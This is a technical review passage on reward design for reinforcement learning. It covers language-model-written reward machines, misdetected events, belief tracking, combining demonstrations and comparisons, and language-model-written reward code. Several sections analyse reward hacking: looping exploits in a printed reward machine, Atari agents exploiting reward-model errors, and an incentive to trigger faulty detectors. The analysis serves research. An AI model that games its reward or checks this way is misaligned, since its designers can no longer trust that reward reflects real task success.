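A foundation model, such as a large language model trained on broad data, can use general knowledge that a single agent's traces don't contain. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model a written description of the task and an image of the environment. One copy, the generator, writes a reward machine. Another, the critic, checks it for missing events, unreachable states, and rewards an agent could exploit. The generator revises the machine over several rounds, and a person can take the critic's place in any round. The model also writes a Python function to detect each event and a short instruction for each machine state.

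For a task where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. Dropping the key before opening the door gives −0.2 and returns the machine to the start. The agent gets these rewards in addition to the environment's own.

The policy also receives the current instruction as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for instructions with similar meanings. Learning to pick up a red key can therefore help the agent pick up a blue one. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a new task made of similar steps without further training.

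The generated machines helped a lot when the environment's own rewards were sparse. On three difficult grid tasks, the agent with a machine earned nearly the maximum reward, while the same algorithm without one made no progress, even with a bonus for exploring. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, the agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. On simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, it usually succeeded more often than an agent with only the sparse reward. Each result is an average of three runs. The main comparisons didn't include machines written by experts, so they don't show how a generated machine compares with a good handmade one.

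The critic did not catch every mistake. A person had to intervene in three of the seven environments or groups of tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues list:

| Task | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | The machine ignored the agent dropping the key | A person asked for the missing transition |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | Rewards were too sparse | A person suggested rewarding progress through doors and rooms |
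| Meta-World | The agent grasped the object but didn't move it to the goal | A person changed the sizes of the rewards |

For another 1,000 grid tasks, a different language model judged whether the machines and their code were correct. Larger models produced correct ones more often, so newer models would probably need less correction than GPT-4o, which wrote the machines for the other tests. But a language model judge can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the machine.

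Even human checks seem to have missed some errors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that none of their machines lets an agent gain reward by looping, but the Meta-World machine printed in the paper does. Approaching the object earns 0.2 and grasping it earns 0.4, while letting go loses 0.4 and returns the machine to the start. Each loop therefore earns 0.2, and 15 loops earn 3.0, more than the 2.9 that the machine gives for going straight to success. This is the same mistake as rewarding the coffee robot for every pick-up. It evidently didn't ruin training, perhaps because the environment also rewards success and repeated grasping takes time. The printed machine for the Minecraft-like world also has an error, since it attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the first stage, where those events have no effect. The agent did learn the whole sequence, so the version used in training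 was presumably different.

A short program could find both errors by adding up the rewards around every loop and checking that each reward belongs to a real transition. These checks are much easier for a reward machine than for a neural reward model, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work. The event detectors are harder to check outside a simulator. The generated Python functions read the simulator's record of what the agent is carrying, whereas a robot with a camera would have to recognise the key in an image.

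## What if the events a reward machine depends on are misdetected?

A reward machine changes state only when the labelling function detects an event, so someone has to supply a detector for events such as "has coffee" or "door open". A physical robot has to detect these events with cameras and other sensors, which are sometimes wrong. Perfect detection is probably the strongest assumption behind reward machines, because a single error can affect the rest of the episode.

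In the machine for the coffee task, a false "coffee" event starts the second stage, and no transition leads back, so the robot goes to the office empty-handed. A missed coffee event does less harm, since the robot can return to the coffee maker and try again. Counterfactual learning can also spread errors. If the detector reports "office" in a corridor, CRM generates an experience in which a robot with coffee earned the reward there.

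### How quickly errors add up

Suppose the coffee detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per step, and its errors are independent. The chance of no false alarm in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one false alarm. At a rate of 0.1%, about 10% do. Keeping that share below 5% requires a rate of at most about one false alarm in 2,000 steps.

Rare events make this worse. Parac and colleagues consider an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probabilities of a real and a false detection are in the ratio 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 to 106 × 0.01 = 1.06. When the sensor fires, the chance that the robot has reached a coffee machine is therefore only 1.98 / (1.98 + 1.06), or about 65%.

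Some false alarms do no harm, because a reward machine ignores events that don't matter at its current stage. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how often label errors put the machine in a wrong state. Their agent had to visit six coloured objects on an 8 by 8 grid, all the red ones first, then blue, then green. At every step, they flipped each of five labels with a probability of 0.5%, 2% or 5%, which put the machine in a wrong state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes respectively.

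### Tracking a belief over machine states

An agent can keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compare three ways to track the state. One, the naive method, accepts every detection as correct. Another, independent belief updating, multiplies the old probability of each machine state by the probability of each possible set of events, then adds up the results that lead to the same new state. For example, after one coffee detection that is 65% reliable, the belief is 35% "no coffee yet" and 65% "has coffee". The policy receives these probabilities as an input.

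This update mistakenly treats repeated observations as new evidence. In one task, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. Suppose it gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. After k digs in that cell, the update gives a probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ that the robot has gold, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct probability is 30% however often it digs, because the cell either has gold or doesn't.

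Their third method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a network to predict the machine state from the whole history, so it can learn that a second dig adds nothing. They tested all three on the gold task and three others:

- **Traffic light:** drive to a package and back without running a red light, which the agent can't see when reversing.
- **Kitchen:** finish three chores whose state is invisible from outside the kitchen.
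- **Colour matching:** steer a simulated robot car to the pillar with the named colour.

Over eight runs per task, the history-based method performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels. A standard agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress on any task. The other two methods did well on some tasks and badly on others.

People still had to write the reward machine, and each of the three larger tasks also required 2,000 episodes labelled with the true events and machine states. These labels are easy to get in a simulator but hard to get elsewhere. If an important transition rarely occurs in those episodes, the network may not learn to recognise it. Training also used the true rewards, so the detectors only gave the agent information and did not change which policy was optimal.

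### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Misdetections are a bigger problem when the agent also has to infer the reward machine, because the exact-matching methods in the previous section would add states to explain each sensor error. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that tolerates such errors better, for small discrete tasks, and Parac and colleagues extended it to continuous ones.

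Prob-IRM converts each sensor reading into a probability, as in the 65% example, and then samples ten possible versions of every run. If a successful run contains a coffee event with probability 0.65 and later an office event with probability 0.9, about six of the ten versions will be "coffee, office" and about three will be "office". More frequent versions get more weight. A solver looks for the machine with the lowest score, which is the machine's length plus the weights of the examples it gets wrong, so it can leave a few odd runs unexplained instead of adding states for them.

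While the agent trains, it tracks a belief over the states of the current machine. At the end of each episode, the algorithm checks the probability that this belief assigned to the actual outcome. It considers a new machine when this probability is typically below about 55%.

The tests used three tasks in the office grid and three in the water world of coloured balls. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, or both the coffee and mail sensors when either event could come first. The comparison methods were a handmade reward machine, an earlier learning method that assumes its labels are correct, and an agent with memory but no reward machine.

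| Method | Office tasks | Water-world tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | Close to the handmade machine, except on the hardest task with the most noise | Close to the handmade machine |
| Learner that trusts its labels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Same pattern, but failed the hardest task even without noise |
| Memory only | Never solved the tasks reliably | Slower on two tasks, no progress on the hardest |

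In the noisiest setting, "80% confidence" means that 80% of detections are correct. Because the office has only two coffee machines among its 108 cells, this requires a sensor that is right on about 99.5% of steps, so the setting is less noisy than it sounds. Even so, performance began to decline when the task required visiting four locations in order, and it collapsed at five. Longer tasks produce fewer successful runs without detection errors, and the solver needs such runs to find the right reward machine.

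They also replaced the artificial sensors with simple trained classifiers, which made various kinds of errors. The resulting policies were suboptimal with both Prob-IRM and the handmade machine, and only slightly worse with Prob-IRM. This suggests that using the noisy labels was at least as hard as learning the machine.

With Prob-IRM, the designer no longer has to write the reward machine, but must still list the possible events and know each sensor's error rates. The agent also has to know for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information, which would mean judging every training episode. The method is also not guaranteed to settle on one machine. Parac and colleagues construct a noise-free case in which it alternates forever between two wrong machines, though they consider this unlikely in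 practice.

### Replacing labels with formulas

Symbolic reward machines replace labels with formulas about the agent's observations. A transition might require that 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, which holds when the robot is in a particular room. Krug and Neider tested these machines on two office tasks, in both discrete and continuous versions, and on a car that must climb the right-hand hill, return to the middle and nearly stop, then climb the left-hand hill.

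When given the machine and the same random seed as QRM, their method matched QRM exactly, because the formulas and labels contained the same information. Ordinary Q-learning did badly, as did a deep version that took the last 100 states as input.

Another version learns the machine from the environment's rewards. The designer supplies either the exact formulas or a template, such as "each variable lies in some interval", whose numbers a solver fills in. This version learned optimal policies in the discrete office. Its policies in the continuous office were good but not optimal, and the boundaries it found for one room were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

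These experiments used exact coordinates, so they don't test misdetection. If a robot's position estimate is off by 10 centimetres, a formula for "in the office" will sometimes be true when the robot is in the corridor. The formula makes the rule easy to inspect but doesn't correct the sensor error. The designer also has to choose a template that can express the right conditions, and either write the reward machine or have an environment that already gives the right rewards.

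### Classifiers and vision-language models as detectors

For camera images, the detector has to be a trained model. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers on recorded trajectories with a label for each event. The agent then uses the classifiers to calculate its own rewards, so it can learn any task that a designer writes as a machine over those events. This worked with limited data in an image-based grid and a simulated robotics task, including for behaviours absent from the recordings. Methods that tried to learn whole instructions at once failed. People still supply the list of events, the labels and a machine for each task, but no rewards.

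RM-VLM replaces most of the labels with answers from a vision-language model. A language model can also write the events and machines. It produced a machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, but the main experiments used the experts' versions.

Its belief update also uses knowledge about which events can occur together. In a worked example by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, every object on a grid has a colour and a shape. If the detector reports "red" but no shape, the agent is probably in an empty cell and the report is a false alarm, so the belief that it has reached a red object rises only to 6%. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the belief rises to 84%. The machines can also include physical requirements, such as unlocking a drawer before opening it, so a false "drawer open" report can't complete the task by itself.

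The random label flips show how much this helps. For the task with six objects, the success rates were:

| Labels flipped | Naive tracking | Independent belief updating | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

On this task, using a belief without the extra knowledge was therefore worse than using no belief, because its probability spread over too many machine states. RM-VLM's version also needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate. At 5% noise, setting the assumed rate to half the true rate did no harm, but setting it to double the true rate reduced success to zero.

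The main tests covered four tasks in each of three settings: the grid, a simulated robot-arm scene and a 3D room. The policies were trained on fixed recordings. RM-VLM beat imitation of the recordings and two methods that use a vision-language model to judge the whole task. When the arm had to put a cube in a drawer, for example, RM-VLM succeeded 87% of the time and none of the others exceeded 6%.

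The vision-language model's labels were 99.6% accurate on the grid. In the robot-arm scene, it correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59% of frames, below the 64% that always answering "no" would have scored. Yet the arm opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of trials, compared with 59% for naive tracking. The machine's unlocking steps probably explain part of this advantage, since the model recognised locks well and the naive version used a machine without those steps. When the task was to close and lock both, the arm succeeded in 53% of trials, compared with 97% with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm raised success to 92% with the same imperfect labels, so the detector was not the only cause of the low success rate.

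Experts supplied the events, reward machines and rules about which events go together. People also wrote a description of each scene and a question for each event. Parac, Ardon and colleagues used some trajectories with true labels to measure the detectors' error rates.

### Can an agent learn to trigger a faulty detector?

Some agents behave as if they were exploiting detection errors. In the 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues, the gold-mining agent with independent belief updating dug repeatedly in one cell, which raised its belief that it had gold. In the kitchen task, the same method often produced an agent that stayed outside while its belief that the chores were done kept rising. With naive tracking, the driving agent often reversed through red lights. But these agents received the true rewards, so digging again in a worthless cell earned nothing. The experiments show that a bad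 detector can mislead an agent, but they don't show that an agent will seek out detection errors for reward.

A robot can have an incentive to seek false detections when the detector also determines the reward. Suppose the coffee detector is reliable except beside the office door, where glare sets it off on 1% of time steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that waits there for a false alarm and then enters the office has an expected discounted reward of about 0.01 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.50. Fetching real coffee in n steps earns a discounted reward of 0.99ⁿ. If the trip takes more than about 70 steps, this is less than 0.50, and the best policy under the detected rewards is to wait by the door.

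Tracking a belief doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. Prob-IRM rewards the agent for increases in its belief that it has made progress, and it treats each detection as independent evidence. If a robot stays at a spot where the coffee sensor keeps firing, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, even if the same error causes every detection. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but report that it had little effect in their experiments.

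Ground-Compose-Reinforce and RM-VLM also calculate rewards from detections. RM-VLM's agents could explore freely only on the grid, where they did as well as agents whose detectors had learned from true labels. A network trained on the vision-language model's answers supplied the labels there, and it was almost perfectly accurate, so the agents had few errors to exploit. In the robot-arm scene, the detectors were poor, but the agents learned from fixed recordings and could not discover new ways to trigger the detectors.

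None of these experiments therefore shows an agent learning to trigger a faulty detector to get reward, but they weren't well suited to revealing this behaviour. Agents have exploited errors in learned reward models, and a faulty detector creates the same incentive. A direct test would let an agent practise freely with a detector that has a known flaw, then compare the rewards it collects with the tasks it completes.

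## What is gained by combining sources of reward information?

A designer usually has more than one kind of evidence about a reward. Someone might steer the coffee robot to the office a few times, compare some clips of its behavior, and later switch it off as it heads for a wet floor. Demonstrations require a person who can do the task, and each comparison gives little information. Combining sources could make up for the weaknesses of each, but this requires a common way to interpret them.

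### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They assume the person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, as in the Boltzmann model. An algorithm that uses this rule needs as input the options the person had and the robot behaviour each one stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
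|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the words |
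| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does with that reward in the training environment |

Suppose delivering coffee has a reward of 2 and taking a detour around a rug has a reward of −1. Crossing the rug has a reward of either −3 or 0, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to each. A person first steers the robot around the rug. The next day, the robot sets off across the rug and the person switches it off.

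If the penalty for crossing the rug is 3, the detour has a return of 1 and crossing has a return of −1, so the person takes the detour with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or 88%. If there is no penalty, the probability is 27%. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate, which becomes the starting point for the next piece of evidence. Switching off has a return of 0.

| Evidence | Probability if the rug costs 3 | Probability if it costs nothing | Updated chance that it costs 3 |
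|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| Person steers around the rug | 88% | 27% | 77% |
| Person switches the robot off | 73% | 12% | 95% |

This calculation assumes that the two choices are independent once the reward is fixed. If the person wrongly believes that the rug is wet, the same mistake explains both choices, and the algorithm counts it twice. The designer also has to specify how reliable each kind of feedback is, and a source whose reliability is set too high can outweigh the others.

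Jeon and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against distance from a table and a person. A hand-written reward worked in two training environments, but many other rewards fit the same behaviour, and some of those brought the arm too close to the person in other environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only rewards that gave the right behaviour in all four environments they examined.

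In an experiment on simulated grids, an algorithm chose whether to ask a simulated person for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful at first because each ruled out many reward functions, while comparisons became more useful later for distinguishing the few that remained. The simulated person made no mistakes, so the best order could differ with real people.

### When the robot assumes the wrong options

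Even a sensible choice can mislead a robot that is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in a flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices.

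The robot can even infer the opposite of the true reward. Suppose a person dislikes walking on the rug, but furniture leaves only two routes, one with 3 metres of rug and one with 4. They take the route with 3 metres. If the robot wrongly assumes that the options had 0, 1 and 3 metres, the person seems to have chosen the route with the most rug.

Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grids, with 24 randomly chosen pairs of option sets for each kind of error. They measured how much true return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's options.

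| Error in the assumed options | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. One case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for half the mean in the last row. The first two rows mirror each other because the person picks the same option from either set, so swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain.

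Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which seems sensible but doesn't remove the problem. In a separate test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal while the robot assumed a wider range of paths, and the loss was still 0.67. Comparisons are safer in this respect because the robot presents both options.

### Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

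Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer's reward works well in the environments the designer had in mind, but not necessarily elsewhere. The probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × the true return of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

where β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. If the training building has no stairs, weights of −10, 0 and 10 on stairs all produce the same behaviour there. A weight of 0 in the written reward is therefore no evidence that stairs are safe. The robot keeps a range of possible weights and plans for the worst of them, so it avoids stairs.

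One approximation turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm computes how the robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids of grass and dirt, with lava appearing only after the designer had written the reward. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had raw sensor readings instead of a lava detector. The task was much harder when each cell was first labelled as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The method also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar things.

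### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Comparisons are of little use until the agent does something worth comparing, and demonstrations can get it to that point. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to imitate an expert, then trained a reward model on comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The agent continued learning from the predicted reward, with an extra penalty that kept it close to the expert's actions in the demonstrated situations. One version also automatically labeled the expert's clips as preferable to the agent's early ones.

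The table shows average scores for that version with its full schedule of 6,800 comparisons, which a program answered using the game's score. The last column gives the average scores of an agent that learned from the same demonstrations and the true reward.

| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
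| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that combining the two sources beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, although their detailed results show eight, all but Private Eye. They describe the agent as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, meaning that it outscored the game tester who gave the demonstrations, but this tester usually lost at Pong. The agent's average score in Breakout was also higher than the tester's, but its scores varied a lot between runs. In most of the other games, the agent did far worse than the tester.

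Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. The agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye with comparisons alone. In Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given score, but they lowered performance in Enduro, where the expert played poorly.

Comparisons from human contractors gave clearly worse results than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball go past to get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which hurt performance most in Montezuma's Revenge.

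Adding demonstrations did not prevent overoptimisation. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a successful reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit the model's errors in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. With continued labelling, they saw temporary drops in score but no lasting exploitation, because new comparisons corrected the reward model once the bad behaviour became common.

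### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the agent inherits the demonstrator's weaknesses. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

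Suppose three clumsy demonstrations move a robot forward by 1, 2 and 3 metres. An algorithm that matches their average would train the robot to move 2 metres. If a person ranks the demonstrations by distance, a reward that increases with distance explains the ranking, and an agent trained on that reward may go much further than 3 metres. A ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which unranked demonstrations cannot do.

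T-REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, takes short clips from pairs of ranked demonstrations and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better. It then fits a reward network to these labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Some labels are wrong, because a bad run can contain a good moment, but a few demonstrations produce thousands of pairs. For the simulated running tasks, Brown and colleagues used 9 to 40 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, and it needs no further labels while the agent trains.

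In the running tasks and Atari games, the agent often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. Conditions in the running tasks were favourable because the demonstrations came from an agent at various stages of training and were ranked by their true return. Brown and colleagues also added a standard hand-written penalty for effort. However, they found that T-REX was robust to substantial errors in the ranking and could learn from a beginner's gradually improving demonstrations.

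T-REX works only if whatever separated the better demonstrations from the worse ones still matters for behavior that surpasses the best demonstration. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments is an example of what can happen when it doesn't.

### Adding information about the task's structure

Demonstrations can also be combined with questions about the stages of a task. Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of subgoals and a detector for each. Their algorithm then repeats three steps:

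1. Ask whether particular sequences of subgoals complete the task. The demonstrator tries each sequence, observes the result, and provides demonstrations of the successful ones.
2. Build a finite automaton that fits the answers. This is like a reward machine without the rewards.
3. Use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward network that takes the automaton's state as an input. If the resulting policy fails too often, find a run that the automaton gets wrong and return to step 1.

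In the hardest test, a simulated aircraft had to visit four types of region in order and then return to the first type, and any other order meant failure. On ten new maps, the method succeeded 96% of the time. A version that stored only which types the aircraft had visited succeeded 11% of the time, and a version without memory almost never succeeded. On the two easier tasks, the simple memory worked nearly as well as the automaton.

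Memarian and colleagues attribute the 11% to the repeated region, because the simple memory cannot record a second visit. This may not be the whole explanation, since that memory distinguishes all the stages of a correct run until the last visit completes it. The memory does not distinguish a correct run from one that visited the same regions in the wrong order, which may also have contributed to the result.

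Weaker assumptions about structure may also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) introduces PRIOR, which assumes that some states in a clip matter more than others. One extra network predicts the end of a clip from its earlier states, and another predicts the person's choice from both clips. PRIOR gives a larger share of the reward to the states that most influence these predictions. It estimates which states matter from simple descriptions of them, such as "at the left edge".

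On an 8 by 8 grid with a perfect simulated teacher, PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to learn a good reward, while PEBBLE needed 96. With 40 comparisons, PEBBLE gave positive rewards everywhere, which can make it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal. But when Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the optimal policy. PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one, but assuming that every step is penalized was enough to solve the task.

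### Demonstrations against preferences on the same problem

Chip designers must position large components, such as memory blocks, before connecting everything else. Experts aim for short wires, but they also consider many things that are hard to put into a formula. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, therefore learned rewards from 50 expert-assisted layouts of one chip, and repeated this for a second chip from another benchmark. They broke each layout into a sequence of placements and used these in two ways.

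The demonstration version used IQ-Learn, which trains one network for both the Q-values and the reward. The preference version assumed that the expert's position for each component was better than a random permitted one. The evaluation measured how often each reward model scored the expert's position above a set of random alternatives.

| Chip | Reward from demonstrations | Reward from preferences |
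|---|---|---|
| First training chip | 77% | 99% |
| New chip, similar to the first | 64% | 99% |
| Second training chip | 78% | 100% |
| New chip, unlike the second | 38% | 9% |

On the unfamiliar chip, the preference reward did no better than a random reward. On seven new chips, the demonstration reward produced wires that were 5.4% shorter on average than those from the preference reward, with much less congestion. The preference reward ranked slightly better on the worst timing delay. The policy network produced better layouts overall when trained with either reward than when trained to minimise wire length.

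These "preferences" compared the expert's choice with a random position and were not human judgements. A random position is usually a poor one, so a reward model can recognise the expert's choice without learning what separates a good layout from an excellent one. IQ-Learn also differs from the preference version by taking later placements into account rather than judging each placement separately. The study is therefore good evidence for IQ-Learn when only finished layouts are available, but weak evidence about whether demonstrations are better than human comparisons. Chen and colleagues did not test a reward that combined the two.

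### Reward code from language models

A language model can write a reward function from a task description, using general knowledge from its training data. Eureka (2023) repeats this process to search for better reward functions. According to the review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Eureka's language model writes several reward programs, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. Eureka then gives the model feedback on how the policies performed and how each reward term behaved, and the model writes new programs. This automates the trial and error that most human designers use.

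Training a policy is a much better test than checking that the code runs, because a loophole may appear only when an agent exploits it. But training also takes a lot of compute. If a search trains 20 candidates for 10,000 steps each and then trains the final policy for 100,000, the total is 300,000 steps. Studies that report only the final 100,000 make the method look three times as efficient as it is.

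Later systems are designed to make the search more efficient. ORSO gives more training to candidates that do well early on. LaRes recalculates the rewards for old experience for each new candidate, as PEBBLE does when its reward model changes. CARD checks code and recorded trajectories to avoid training a policy after every revision. However, a search that reuses the same environments and random seeds may select a reward that works only with them, so the final test needs new ones.

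Some systems use human feedback to correct reward code. In REvolve, people judge the trained behaviour, and a language model uses comments such as "too aggressive" to modify and combine the best reward programs. ELEMENTAL uses demonstrations instead. Its language model suggests which features matter, and inverse reinforcement learning estimates their weights. This reduces the work of choosing features by hand, though a feature the model leaves out still can't get a weight.

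Language models can often correctly specify that a reward should rise as a distance shrinks, but they are less reliable at setting the size of each term. R* separates these problems by first searching for a good structure, meaning the terms the reward contains, and then adjusting their weights through preference learning, with a language model as the critic.

Other recent work reuses learned rewards or limits the harm they can do. ReWiND (2025) learns a reward model from a small set of demonstrations and applies it to new written instructions without further demonstrations. *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress from several camera views and adds the estimates to the reward as shaping that preserves the optimal policies. ARM-FM has a language model write a reward machine, whose stages are easier to check than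 unrestricted code.

It is hard to say which of these approaches works best. The *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* review found that studies use different tasks and search budgets, and often don't report failed candidates or the human work involved. If ten successful policies were all trained with the same generated reward, they don't show that the language model would write an equally good reward the next time.
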